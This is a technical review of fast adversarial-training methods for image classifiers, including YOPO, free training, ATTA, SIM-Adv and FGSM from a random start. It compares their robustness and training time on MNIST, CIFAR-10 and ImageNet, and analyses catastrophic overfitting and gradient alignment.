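*FreeLB* contains a simpler objection. In Zhang and colleagues' code the first layer is linear, so its derivative is constant. Because p is also frozen, all n steps in a round point in the same direction and together equal one step n times as long. Clipping doesn't change this, because a pixel that reaches the edge of the budget stays there for the rest of the round. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 therefore finds the same perturbation as five PGD steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 finds the same one as three steps of 10/255, each longer than the whole budget of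 8/255.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. YOPO-5-10 kept 96.27% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 96.56% for PGD-40 training. It reached that accuracy within 250 seconds, while PGD-40 training needed more than 1,250. Training with fewer PGD steps reduced accuracy to 77.00% for PGD-10 and 42.39% for PGD-5.

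For CIFAR-10, they trained a fairly small PreAct-ResNet-18 and a 34-layer wide residual network (WRN-34), both at 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-20, and the times are for the WRN-34.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust | WRN-34 clean | WRN-34 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 88.19% | 32.51% | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 86.63% | 37.78% | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
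| PGD-10 | 84.82% | 41.61% | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | – | – | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.14% | 38.18% | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 83.99% | 44.72% | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was more robust than PGD-10 on both networks. Zhang and colleagues claim comparable robustness in a fifth to a quarter of PGD's GPU time, and on the WRN-34 the speedup was slightly larger, at 5.7 times. A factor of 2.6 came from training YOPO for 40 epochs and PGD for 105. The remaining factor of 2.2 came from faster epochs, which took 11.9 minutes for YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 for PGD-10, as expected from five passes instead of eleven.

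YOPO may need fewer epochs partly because each weight update uses five perturbed versions of the minibatch, but the tables include no PGD network trained for 40 epochs. PGD might not have needed all 105 epochs either, since Cheng and colleagues found that PGD-10 was more robust after 50 epochs than after 200.

YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 perturbation steps, but YOPO-3-5 was less robust by 6.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 4.9 on the WRN-34. This fits both the bound of Seidman and colleagues and the objection in *FreeLB*, since three steps of 10/255 make a crude search. On the ResNet-18, YOPO-5-3 still beat PGD-5 training, which uses the same number of perturbation passes, by 6.9 points. If YOPO's low-compute steps amount to longer ordinary ones, that lead must come from the step size, the summed weight gradients or the training schedule. A PGD-5 run with steps of 6/255 would have helped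 to separate these explanations.

The experiments with TRADES come closer to isolating the effect of a search that needs less computation. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. All these ResNet-18 runs lasted 105 epochs. Zhang and colleagues found that summing the weight gradients didn't help here, so they used only the final perturbation.

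| Training | Clean | Under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with 10 PGD steps | 86.14% | 44.50% | 633 |
| TRADES with YOPO-3-4 | 87.82% | 46.13% | 259 |
| TRADES with YOPO-2-5 | 88.15% | 42.48% | 218 |

With YOPO-3-4, training was 2.4 times as fast and the network was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. That is probably a fairer estimate of the speedup from the faster search than the factor of five, though the question about step size remains open.

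#### The comparison with free training

Zhang and colleagues ran the official code for Free-8 and reported that YOPO-5-3 reached comparable robustness in about two thirds of the time. Shafahi and colleagues replied that YOPO's figures came from a larger network and minibatches of 256 images, both of which raise robustness. When they matched both, Free-10 reached 48.03% under PGD-20, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3. The difference is five of the 10,000 test images, and neither group reported repeated runs of these settings.

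The difference in training time is not strong evidence either. YOPO-5-3 runs for 40 epochs at five passes each, which equals 200 ordinary epochs, and the usual CIFAR-10 schedule for Free-8 is also about 200. If Zhang and colleagues kept that schedule, the gap between 476 and 667 minutes is probably due more to the software than to the algorithms.

### Storing perturbations between epochs

Free-m builds up perturbations by replaying each minibatch. Another way is to store a separate perturbation for each training image and start from it the next time that image is used.

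ATTA, short for "adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples", works this way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Transferable Adversarial Examples*, first released in December 2019, found that images perturbed to fool the network in one epoch usually still fool it in the following epochs. Each epoch can therefore continue the previous epoch's search. In its one-step form, the perturbed copy of image i in epoch j is

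$$x_i^{j} = \Pi\big(x_i^{j-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i^{j-1}, y_i))\big)$$

This is the PGD step, but each example gets one step per epoch instead of all its steps in a row. Each minibatch takes two gradient passes, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. As in Free-m, the older steps were computed on earlier versions of the network, but the delay is much longer because a whole epoch of weight updates separates one step from the next.

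Zheng and colleagues claim that their method trains 12 to 14 times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with comparable robustness, and that it raises accuracy under attack by up to 7.2% on CIFAR-10. Replacing PGD-10's eleven passes with two would make training only 5.5 times faster. So unless the competing method had a much longer inner loop, the CIFAR-10 speedup must also come partly from a shorter training schedule, as YOPO's did.

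*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (February 2020) proposed SIM-Adv, which follows the same plan but discards the perturbation every n₂ epochs and starts again from the clean image. Each epoch adds one step of size ε/n₁. Perturbations are weak just after a reset, so n₂ is set larger than n₁, which the paper calls over-perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 10, a pixel can reach the limit ε in two epochs, and the search continues for eight more.

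The paper compares SIM-Adv with its own implementation of free training and with multi-step training from a random start. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. The attacks used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on the other two datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST robust | Fashion-MNIST robust |
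|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-8 (CIFAR-10), Free-10 (others) | 73.96% | 38.63% | 0.70% | 3.99% |
| SIM-Adv | 77.21% | 43.78% | 92.89% | 66.88% |
| Multi-step | 81.08% | 46.74% | 94.29% | 69.72% |

On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv took 7.4 hours, free training 7.2 and a similar multi-step method 31. SIM-Adv was about three points less robust than the multi-step method but took about a quarter of the time. On MNIST, the free-trained network resisted FGSM on 95.94% of images but failed almost completely against the longer attack, a known problem with one-step training. The paper attributes this to free training's step size, which equals the full perturbation budget, so steps from a clean image mostly reach the corners of the allowed region. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less convincing because this version of Free-8 was 12 points less accurate on clean images than the one Shafahi and colleagues had trained,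 though the two versions used different networks.

### Memory and random cropping

Free-m keeps perturbations for a single minibatch, while these methods keep one for every image in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so its perturbations take up about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at the usual 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, would need about 770 gigabytes. Storing each value in one byte reduces this to about 190 gigabytes, still far more than a graphics card can hold, so the training code would have to load and save perturbations continually.

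Random cropping can misalign a stored perturbation with the image. CIFAR-10 training usually adds a four-pixel border to each image, cuts out a random window of the original size, and mirrors half of the results. The next epoch's window can be up to eight pixels away horizontally or vertically, so the old perturbation will fall on the wrong parts of the picture. The code can avoid this by storing the perturbation in the coordinates of the bordered image and applying the new crop and mirroring to both the image and the perturbation. Pixels that were outside the last window then have older perturbations than their neighbours. ImageNet training normally rescales the crops too, and rescaling a perturbation blends neighbouring values, which weakens any fine pattern in it.

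### How far researchers took these methods up

FGSM from a random start appeared within weeks of ATTA and does not require storing perturbations or recording how images were cropped. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe single-step methods as more effective than free training and YOPO. They describe ATTA as about as robust as FGSM from a random start, but include it among the methods that can suffer catastrophic overfitting, so storing perturbations does not by itself prevent that failure. Their overview of fast methods does not mention SIM-Adv.

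Stored perturbations stayed in use longer as a component of other methods. Huang and colleagues use very small steps for some images. From a random start, these steps could never reach most of the allowed region, so they start from ATTA's stored perturbations and let the steps add up over the epochs. FGSM-PGI, a later single-step method, also starts from stored perturbations. *FreeLB* applied YOPO's summed weight gradients to language models but used ordinary full passes to compute the perturbation.

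## FGSM from a random start (2020)

Free-m starts each minibatch from the previous minibatch's perturbations, and ATTA starts each image from the perturbation it had one epoch earlier. In January 2020, Wong and colleagues replaced these perturbations with random noise and got robust networks from FGSM training, which researchers had given up on. Their method, FGSM-RS, takes two gradient passes per minibatch and stores nothing between minibatches. It trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, while the original PGD-7 code ran for more than three days. Most of that difference comes from a shorter schedule and a smaller network, which speed up PGD training just as much.

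### The algorithm

For each minibatch, training goes through three steps:

1. Draw every entry of the perturbation δ at random, with equal probability anywhere between −ε and ε.
2. Run one forward and backward pass on x + δ and take a single step of size α, then clip: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε). The recommended step is α = 1.25ε.
3. Run a second pass on the new x + δ and update the weights.

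Unlike Free-m, FGSM-RS computes the perturbation for the current images and weights, but it discards the weight gradient from the first pass.

With a perturbation budget ε of 8/255, the step is 10/255, or 1.25ε. When a pixel's gradient is positive, a perturbation that starts at −ε ends at 0.25ε, and clipping limits any that starts above −0.25ε to ε. On average, 62.5% of the pixels end with a perturbation of size ε, and the sizes of the rest are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. Plain FGSM gives every pixel with a nonzero gradient a perturbation of size ε.

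The idea came from comparing old FGSM training with free training. Both take full-size FGSM steps, but only free training had produced networks that resist PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts from a perturbation carried over from earlier images, which is normally not zero. According to *Free adversarial training* (2020), a set of online notes on the method, a reviewer of the 2019 paper had already found carrying it over poorly justified and asked what would happen without it. Wong and colleagues also saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images should be a good starting point for new ones, and guessed that the benefit came from starting anywhere except zero.

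Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start for FGSM in 2017, without getting networks that withstood full-strength PGD. Their version moves each pixel by exactly half the budget, up or down at random, and then takes a step of half the budget. Each pixel ends up either unchanged or at the edge. Wong and colleagues ran both versions and the two combinations between them on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, ten times each:

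| Random start | Step | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Anywhere in ±0.30 | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Anywhere in ±0.30 | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

With the 2017 version, the standard deviation across runs exceeds the mean, so some runs must have ended with considerable robustness and others with almost none. Most of the improvement comes from starting at a random point anywhere in the perturbation budget, and the longer step helps only when combined with that start.

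### Start and step size on CIFAR-10

The main ablation used a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and colleagues trained each version for 30 epochs, which took about 12 minutes, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Start | Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
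| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Any nonzero start gave more than 42% robust accuracy. Random noise beat the inherited perturbation by 1.6 points, which supports the reviewer's suspicion that inheriting it has no special value. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 added another two points.

The zero start and the step of 16/255 both fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single training step but not other perturbations in the budget. A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so it moves every pixel to the edge of the allowed range wherever it started, which undoes most of the effect of the random start. In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10/255 and fell to zero above 11/255, so the recommended setting is very close to one that fails completely.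 Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the failure, because the two failed networks classify clean images at least as well as the best robust one.

Stopping training early preserves part of the robustness. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training minibatch, which takes almost no compute, and stopped if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, robust accuracy was 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the step of 16/255, but clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training ended before the learning rate came down.

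### Speed-ups from ordinary training

The rest of the time saving comes from techniques for training ordinary networks quickly, which DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition, had encouraged. Entrants tried to reach a fixed accuracy, 94% on CIFAR-10 or 93% on ImageNet, as fast or as cheaply as possible (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*). Wong and colleagues used two of these techniques in all their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments.

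A cyclic learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to a high peak and then falls back to zero. The usual stepwise schedule keeps the rate constant for many epochs, divides it by ten when progress stalls, and repeats this two or three times. Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 both ways. The stepwise schedule reached 91.2% accuracy after about 80,000 weight updates, and a single cycle reached 92.4% after 10,000. They attribute the gain to the regularising effect of large learning rates, so other forms of regularisation have to be weaker.

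Wong and colleagues chose the peak by raising the learning rate as far as they could without making the training loss diverge. They used 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but only 0.04 for Free-8. Free-8 probably needs smaller steps because it updates the weights eight times in a row on the same images. The lower peak may be why free training gained less from the cyclic schedule than the other two methods.

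The other technique is mixed precision, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks can train this way without losing accuracy if two problems are solved. Small weight updates can be lost to rounding, so training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and adds the updates to that. Very small gradients can also round to zero, so training multiplies the loss by a constant to keep them within range. The method nearly halves memory use. The survey *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that early experiments ran two to six times faster on graphics cards with suitable hardware.

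Low precision can distort robustness tests, because badly rounded gradients produce weaker attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) therefore trained their networks in half precision but tested them in single precision.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also changed the image size during training. They began with large minibatches of images resized to 160 pixels, moved to 352 pixels, and finished with small minibatches of whole images. Early epochs therefore need little computation per image, and the network still trains on full detail before the end. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018), which describes another fast-training project, lists the same technique among its main methods. Wong and colleagues also exempted the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations inside the network, from weight decay,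 the penalty that keeps weights small.

### Where the speed-up came from

Wong and colleagues searched for the smallest number of epochs with which each method reaches 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They ran every method at many different lengths, three times each, with a complete learning-rate cycle in every run. They also timed the original PGD-7 and Free-8 code on their own hardware. The table adds the epoch-equivalents and the time for each one:

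| Training | Epochs | Minutes | Epoch-equivalents | Seconds per epoch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 4,966 | 1,640 | 182 |
| Free-8, original code | 205 | 674 | 205 | 198 |
| PGD-7, fast set-up | 10 | 17.5 | 80 | 13.1 |
| Free-8, fast set-up | 80 | 17.4 | 80 | 13.1 |
| FGSM-RS, fast set-up | 15 | 6.3 | 30 | 12.7 |

Training time fell by a factor of about 780 between the original PGD-7 code and FGSM-RS. Speeding up PGD-7 without changing its inner loop cut the time from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284. Replacing its seven steps with one random-start step then made training 2.8 times as fast.

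Counting gradient passes gives almost the same speedup for the change of method. PGD-7 and Free-8 each needed 80 epoch-equivalents and FGSM-RS needed 30, a ratio of 2.7. All three methods take about 13 seconds per epoch-equivalent in the fast set-up, so the speedup comes from using fewer passes, not from better software. An epoch of FGSM-RS takes a quarter as many passes as an epoch of PGD-7, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs to reach the target and PGD-7 needed only 10.

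The 284-fold speedup has two parts. PGD-7 ran for 10 epochs instead of 205, 20.5 times fewer, and each epoch-equivalent took about 14 times less time. The cyclic schedule explains much of the reduction in epochs but not all of it. The 10 epochs came from a search for the shortest run that reaches 45%, and the table contains no such search for the original code. When Wong and colleagues trained PGD-7 for 40 epochs, enough for much higher robustness, it took 68.8 minutes and used only about five times fewer epochs than the original code.

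Each epoch-equivalent is faster mainly because the network is smaller. The original code trains a wide residual network, which by a rough count needs about 12 times as many multiplications per image as the ResNet-18 in the fast set-up. Mixed precision probably contributed much less. When Wong and colleagues timed the same network on ImageNet with and without it, mixed precision made FGSM-RS 1.2 times as fast and Free-4 1.35 times as fast. Dividing the 14-fold saving by these figures leaves a factor of 10 to 12, close to the ratio of the multiplication counts.

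In the notes to their code, *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (2019), Wong, Rice and Kolter instead credit mixed precision and the learning-rate schedule with cutting PGD training from three and a half days to just over an hour, a factor of about 72. They do not mention the smaller network. But the schedule accounts for only a factor of five, and most of the remaining factor of 14 comes from the smaller network, so a researcher who needs the wide network can expect to save far less time. Their advice to use both techniques still holds, because each takes only a few lines of code and works with any form of adversarial training.

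### Is FGSM-RS as robust as PGD training?

Wong and colleagues write in their abstract that FGSM training from a random start is "as effective as PGD-based training". For CIFAR-10, this claim is based on a comparison with older published networks. The PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.80% robust accuracy and the Free-8 network had 46.33%. The FGSM-RS network had 46.06%, though it was smaller and was tested against a stronger attack.

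They also trained PGD-7 and Free-8 in the fast set-up, with the same network and attack as FGSM-RS:

| Training | Epochs | Epoch-equivalents | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 60 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Free-8 | 96 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 320 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In the paper's own matched comparison, PGD-7 is 4.6 points more robust than FGSM-RS, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally effective. FGSM-RS is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images, but this offsets only a small part of the gap. Compared with free training, FGSM-RS has nearly the same robust accuracy, is 5.4 points more accurate on clean images, and takes a little over half the time.

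The PGD-7 result is also surprising because a small network trained for 40 epochs beat the wide one trained for 205, even though it faced a stronger attack. Robust overfitting during the long published run is a likely reason.

The 45% target affects the timing comparison too. It is just below FGSM-RS's best result and more than five points below PGD-7's. Only PGD-7 reached 50%, so a target that high would leave no FGSM-RS time to compare. In the longer runs, FGSM-RS takes between a fifth and a sixth of PGD-7's time, a larger speedup than the factor of 2.8, but the resulting network is less robust.

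Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the comparison, training the same network for 30 epochs with both FGSM-RS and PGD-10. They averaged five training runs and tested with the same type of attack on 1,000 test images. FGSM-RS reached 45.10% accuracy and PGD-10 reached 50.04%, a gap of 4.9 points. They also trained with PGD-2, which started from the clean image and took two steps of half the budget. It reached 48.43%, closing about two thirds of the gap with one extra pass per minibatch. This took 90 epoch-equivalents, compared with 60 for FGSM-RS. Under AutoAttack, their FGSM-RS networks had 42.80% accuracy.

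Longer training can't simply make up the difference. In the notes to their code, Wong and colleagues list long runs and fine-tuning with very small learning rates among the causes of complete failure in FGSM-RS. The short cyclic schedule therefore saves time and is partly a safeguard against such failure. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, which proposes an alternative, also describes FGSM-RS as potentially unstable and less robust than the best multi-step training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast methods using identical networks and training settings.

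#### Exact verification on MNIST

A network trained on a weak attack might appear robust only because PGD can't find its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to rule this out in at least one case. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so a computer can write the search for a harmful perturbation as a set of linear equations and inequalities with an on-off variable for each unit. A solver then either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists within the budget, and misleading gradients can't affect the result.

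"Fast is better than free" compares two small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, one with FGSM-RS and one with 40-step PGD. Both scored 99.20% on clean images.

| Training | Under PGD, budget 0.1 | Verified, budget 0.1 | Under PGD, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM-RS | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved the FGSM-RS network robust on 96.8% of the images and the PGD network on 96.7%. The attack had overstated robustness by less than a point for each. These proofs are much stronger evidence than another attack could give, but they cover only a third of the budget used in training. At 0.3, the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time, and PGD training leads by 1.1 points under the attack. Networks for CIFAR-10 were too large to verify at any budget.

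### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments compare FGSM-RS with free training only. Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti cards, using 15 epochs for FGSM-RS, and tested them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free-4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
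| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free-4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

FGSM-RS and free training have nearly equal robust accuracy at 2/255, and free training is 0.9 points ahead at 4/255. FGSM-RS is faster, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5.0 points lower at 4/255. Since PGD-2 clearly beat Free-4 at 4/255 in the 2019 experiments, a matched PGD network would probably beat FGSM-RS by several points too.

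The 4.3-fold speedup includes the effect of mixed precision, which only FGSM-RS used in this table. When Free-4 also used mixed precision, it took 38.8 hours, and FGSM-RS was 3.2 times as fast. This is again close to the ratio of passes, with 92 epoch-equivalents for Free-4 and 30 for FGSM-RS. Changing the image size hardly altered the average time per pass, which was 24 minutes for FGSM-RS and 25 for Free-4. An FGSM-RS pass took about 10 minutes in the first phase and 48 in the last. If changing the size saved time, it did so by helping the network learn in fewer epochs.

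The same techniques might also have let free training use fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues tested this at 4/255 by running Free-3 on the FGSM-RS schedule. With the same number of passes as FGSM-RS, it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy, 2.4 points less than FGSM-RS. They had not tuned the schedule for free training and warned against concluding that the techniques don't suit free training.

The random start itself seems to matter much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same training schedule and compared FGSM-RS with plain FGSM from a zero start:

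| Budget | Plain FGSM, clean | Plain FGSM, robust | FGSM-RS, clean | FGSM-RS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.7% | 42.1% | 59.3% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 56.9% | 30.6% | 55.3% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 51.5% | 20.6% | 36.6% | 0.1% |

On ImageNet, plain FGSM was more accurate than FGSM-RS on both clean and attacked images at the two budgets Wong and colleagues had tested, so Goodfellow's original step with a fast schedule would have been enough for their result. At 6/255, FGSM-RS lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM kept it, the reverse of what usually happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the collapse at 6/255 may not happen every time.

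## Catastrophic overfitting and its first explanation (2020)

A network trained with FGSM-RS can abruptly lose its robustness. Within about an epoch, its accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on training images, while its accuracy under the single-step attack used in training stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in January 2020. In July, Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed it to the loss no longer being nearly linear around each image. In October, Kim, Lee and Lee pointed to harmful perturbations shorter than the full training step in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. The problem was still under study in 2025, when the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* devoted its second part to it.

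### What happens to the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy on test images under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Afterwards FGSM was almost useless as an attack, but the network kept training on its perturbations. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports a similar decline in the strength of single-step attacks during training on MNIST.

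The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, which is how *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the failure. The paper also reports it with a different one-step attack, so the failure is not specific to FGSM's formula.

A collapsed network can classify FGSM images better than clean ones. Kim and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs and measured 95.1% accuracy on FGSM images and 84.5% on clean test images. FGSM computes its step from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network has probably learned to use it.

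The collapse isn't always permanent. In a run that Kim and colleagues tracked epoch by epoch, robustness to PGD fell sharply at epoch 22, came back around epoch 45, and disappeared for good soon after epoch 70.

### Detecting the collapse and stopping early

Because the collapse also affects training images, a small test on them can detect it. Wong and colleagues run five-step PGD on one training minibatch, which takes about six gradient passes, compared with about 780 for an epoch of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10. If accuracy on this test suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the weights from before the drop.

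With early stopping, plain FGSM kept 38.86% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255 kept 40.38%. Both otherwise ended at zero. Judging by the training times, the two runs stopped after roughly two thirds and three quarters of their 30 epochs. The learning rate was still high then, which explains the low clean accuracy of about 71%.

A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets but doesn't eliminate catastrophic overfitting. With 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255, but FGSM-RS had no robustness at 10/255. Early stopping also works less well at larger budgets. At 16/255, it gave FGSM-RS 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training under the same stopping rule.

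#### The difference from robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is slower than catastrophic overfitting and leaves the network robust on its training images, whereas catastrophic overfitting reduces robust accuracy to near zero on both training and test images. Kim and colleagues trained a network with PGD-2 for 200 epochs. By the end, it had nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on training images, but only 36.0% under PGD-50 on test images. A 30-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate had reached 45.0% on test images.

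Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training for as long as 200 epochs, but robust accuracy on test images still declined slightly with longer training.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues argued that training examples must span the whole perturbation budget. Plain FGSM changes pixel values only by −ε, 0 or ε, so a network could become robust at those values and stay vulnerable in between. A random start supplies the values in between. As evidence, they attacked a collapsed network with PGD and found that many entries of the perturbations lay between zero and the edge of the budget, whereas on a robust network most lay near the edge.

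Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing the intermediate values from PGD training. They ran PGD-10 as usual, then moved every entry of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε. The resulting networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training examples therefore don't need to cover the range between −ε and ε, at least when the perturbation is computed over several steps.

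#### The length of the perturbation

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter on average. Length here means the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With d pixel values, a plain FGSM perturbation has length √d·ε. For FGSM-RS with a step α between 0 and 2ε, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

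The proof computes the average squared change of one pixel value and multiplies it by d, which gives the exact average squared length. The square root of this is an upper bound on the average length, and a very close one when d is in the thousands.

At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the 62.5% of entries that end at the edge of the budget each have a square of ε², and the squares of the rest average about 0.44ε². The overall average is 0.789ε², with a square root of 0.89ε. An FGSM-RS perturbation at 8/255 is thus about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. At α = 2ε the formula gives the full length, and FGSM-RS with that step collapsed as plain FGSM did.

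Length matters because FGSM trusts a straight-line approximation of the loss. To second order,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The last term is the error of the straight line, and it shrinks with the square of the length. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked the claim by measurement. They set growing fractions of a perturbation's entries to zero, leaving its largest entry at ε, and the approximation error fell with the length.

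If length is what counts, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM-RS. They trained both at 8/255 with early stopping, five times each:

| Training | Step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| Plain FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

Shortening the step by one brightness level gave almost all the benefit of the random start, which is strong evidence that randomness is unnecessary on CIFAR-10. With a shorter step, however, the network never trains on the outer part of the budget, and at large budgets it ends up less robust than a PGD-trained one.

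Wong and colleagues' ablation of the starting point also fits the length explanation better than their own. In the version that starts from the previous minibatch's perturbation and takes a step of ε, each entry of the perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or ε, apart from clipping to valid brightness values. They had blamed the collapse on this restricted set of values, yet the network stayed robust. If the gradient signs of successive minibatches are unrelated, a third of the entries are zero on average and the perturbation has 0.82 times its full length, the same as for a random start with a step of ε.

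But length can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST, the random start of exactly half the budget, followed by a full step, produces perturbations of about 0.79 of full length by the same kind of calculation. It gave far less robustness than a random start anywhere in the budget, which produces only slightly longer perturbations. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge contradicts their other results. Their modified PGD training also used full-length perturbations throughout without collapsing. Long perturbations seem to be dangerous mainly when a single gradient determines their direction.

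### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the pixel gradient is the same everywhere inside the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

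Each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear inside the budget and near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Alignment is high at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it is at least 0.5 for a one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights when the numbers of filters and image patches are very large. They measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. This explains why FGSM training works at first, but not why training later leaves the region where FGSM works.

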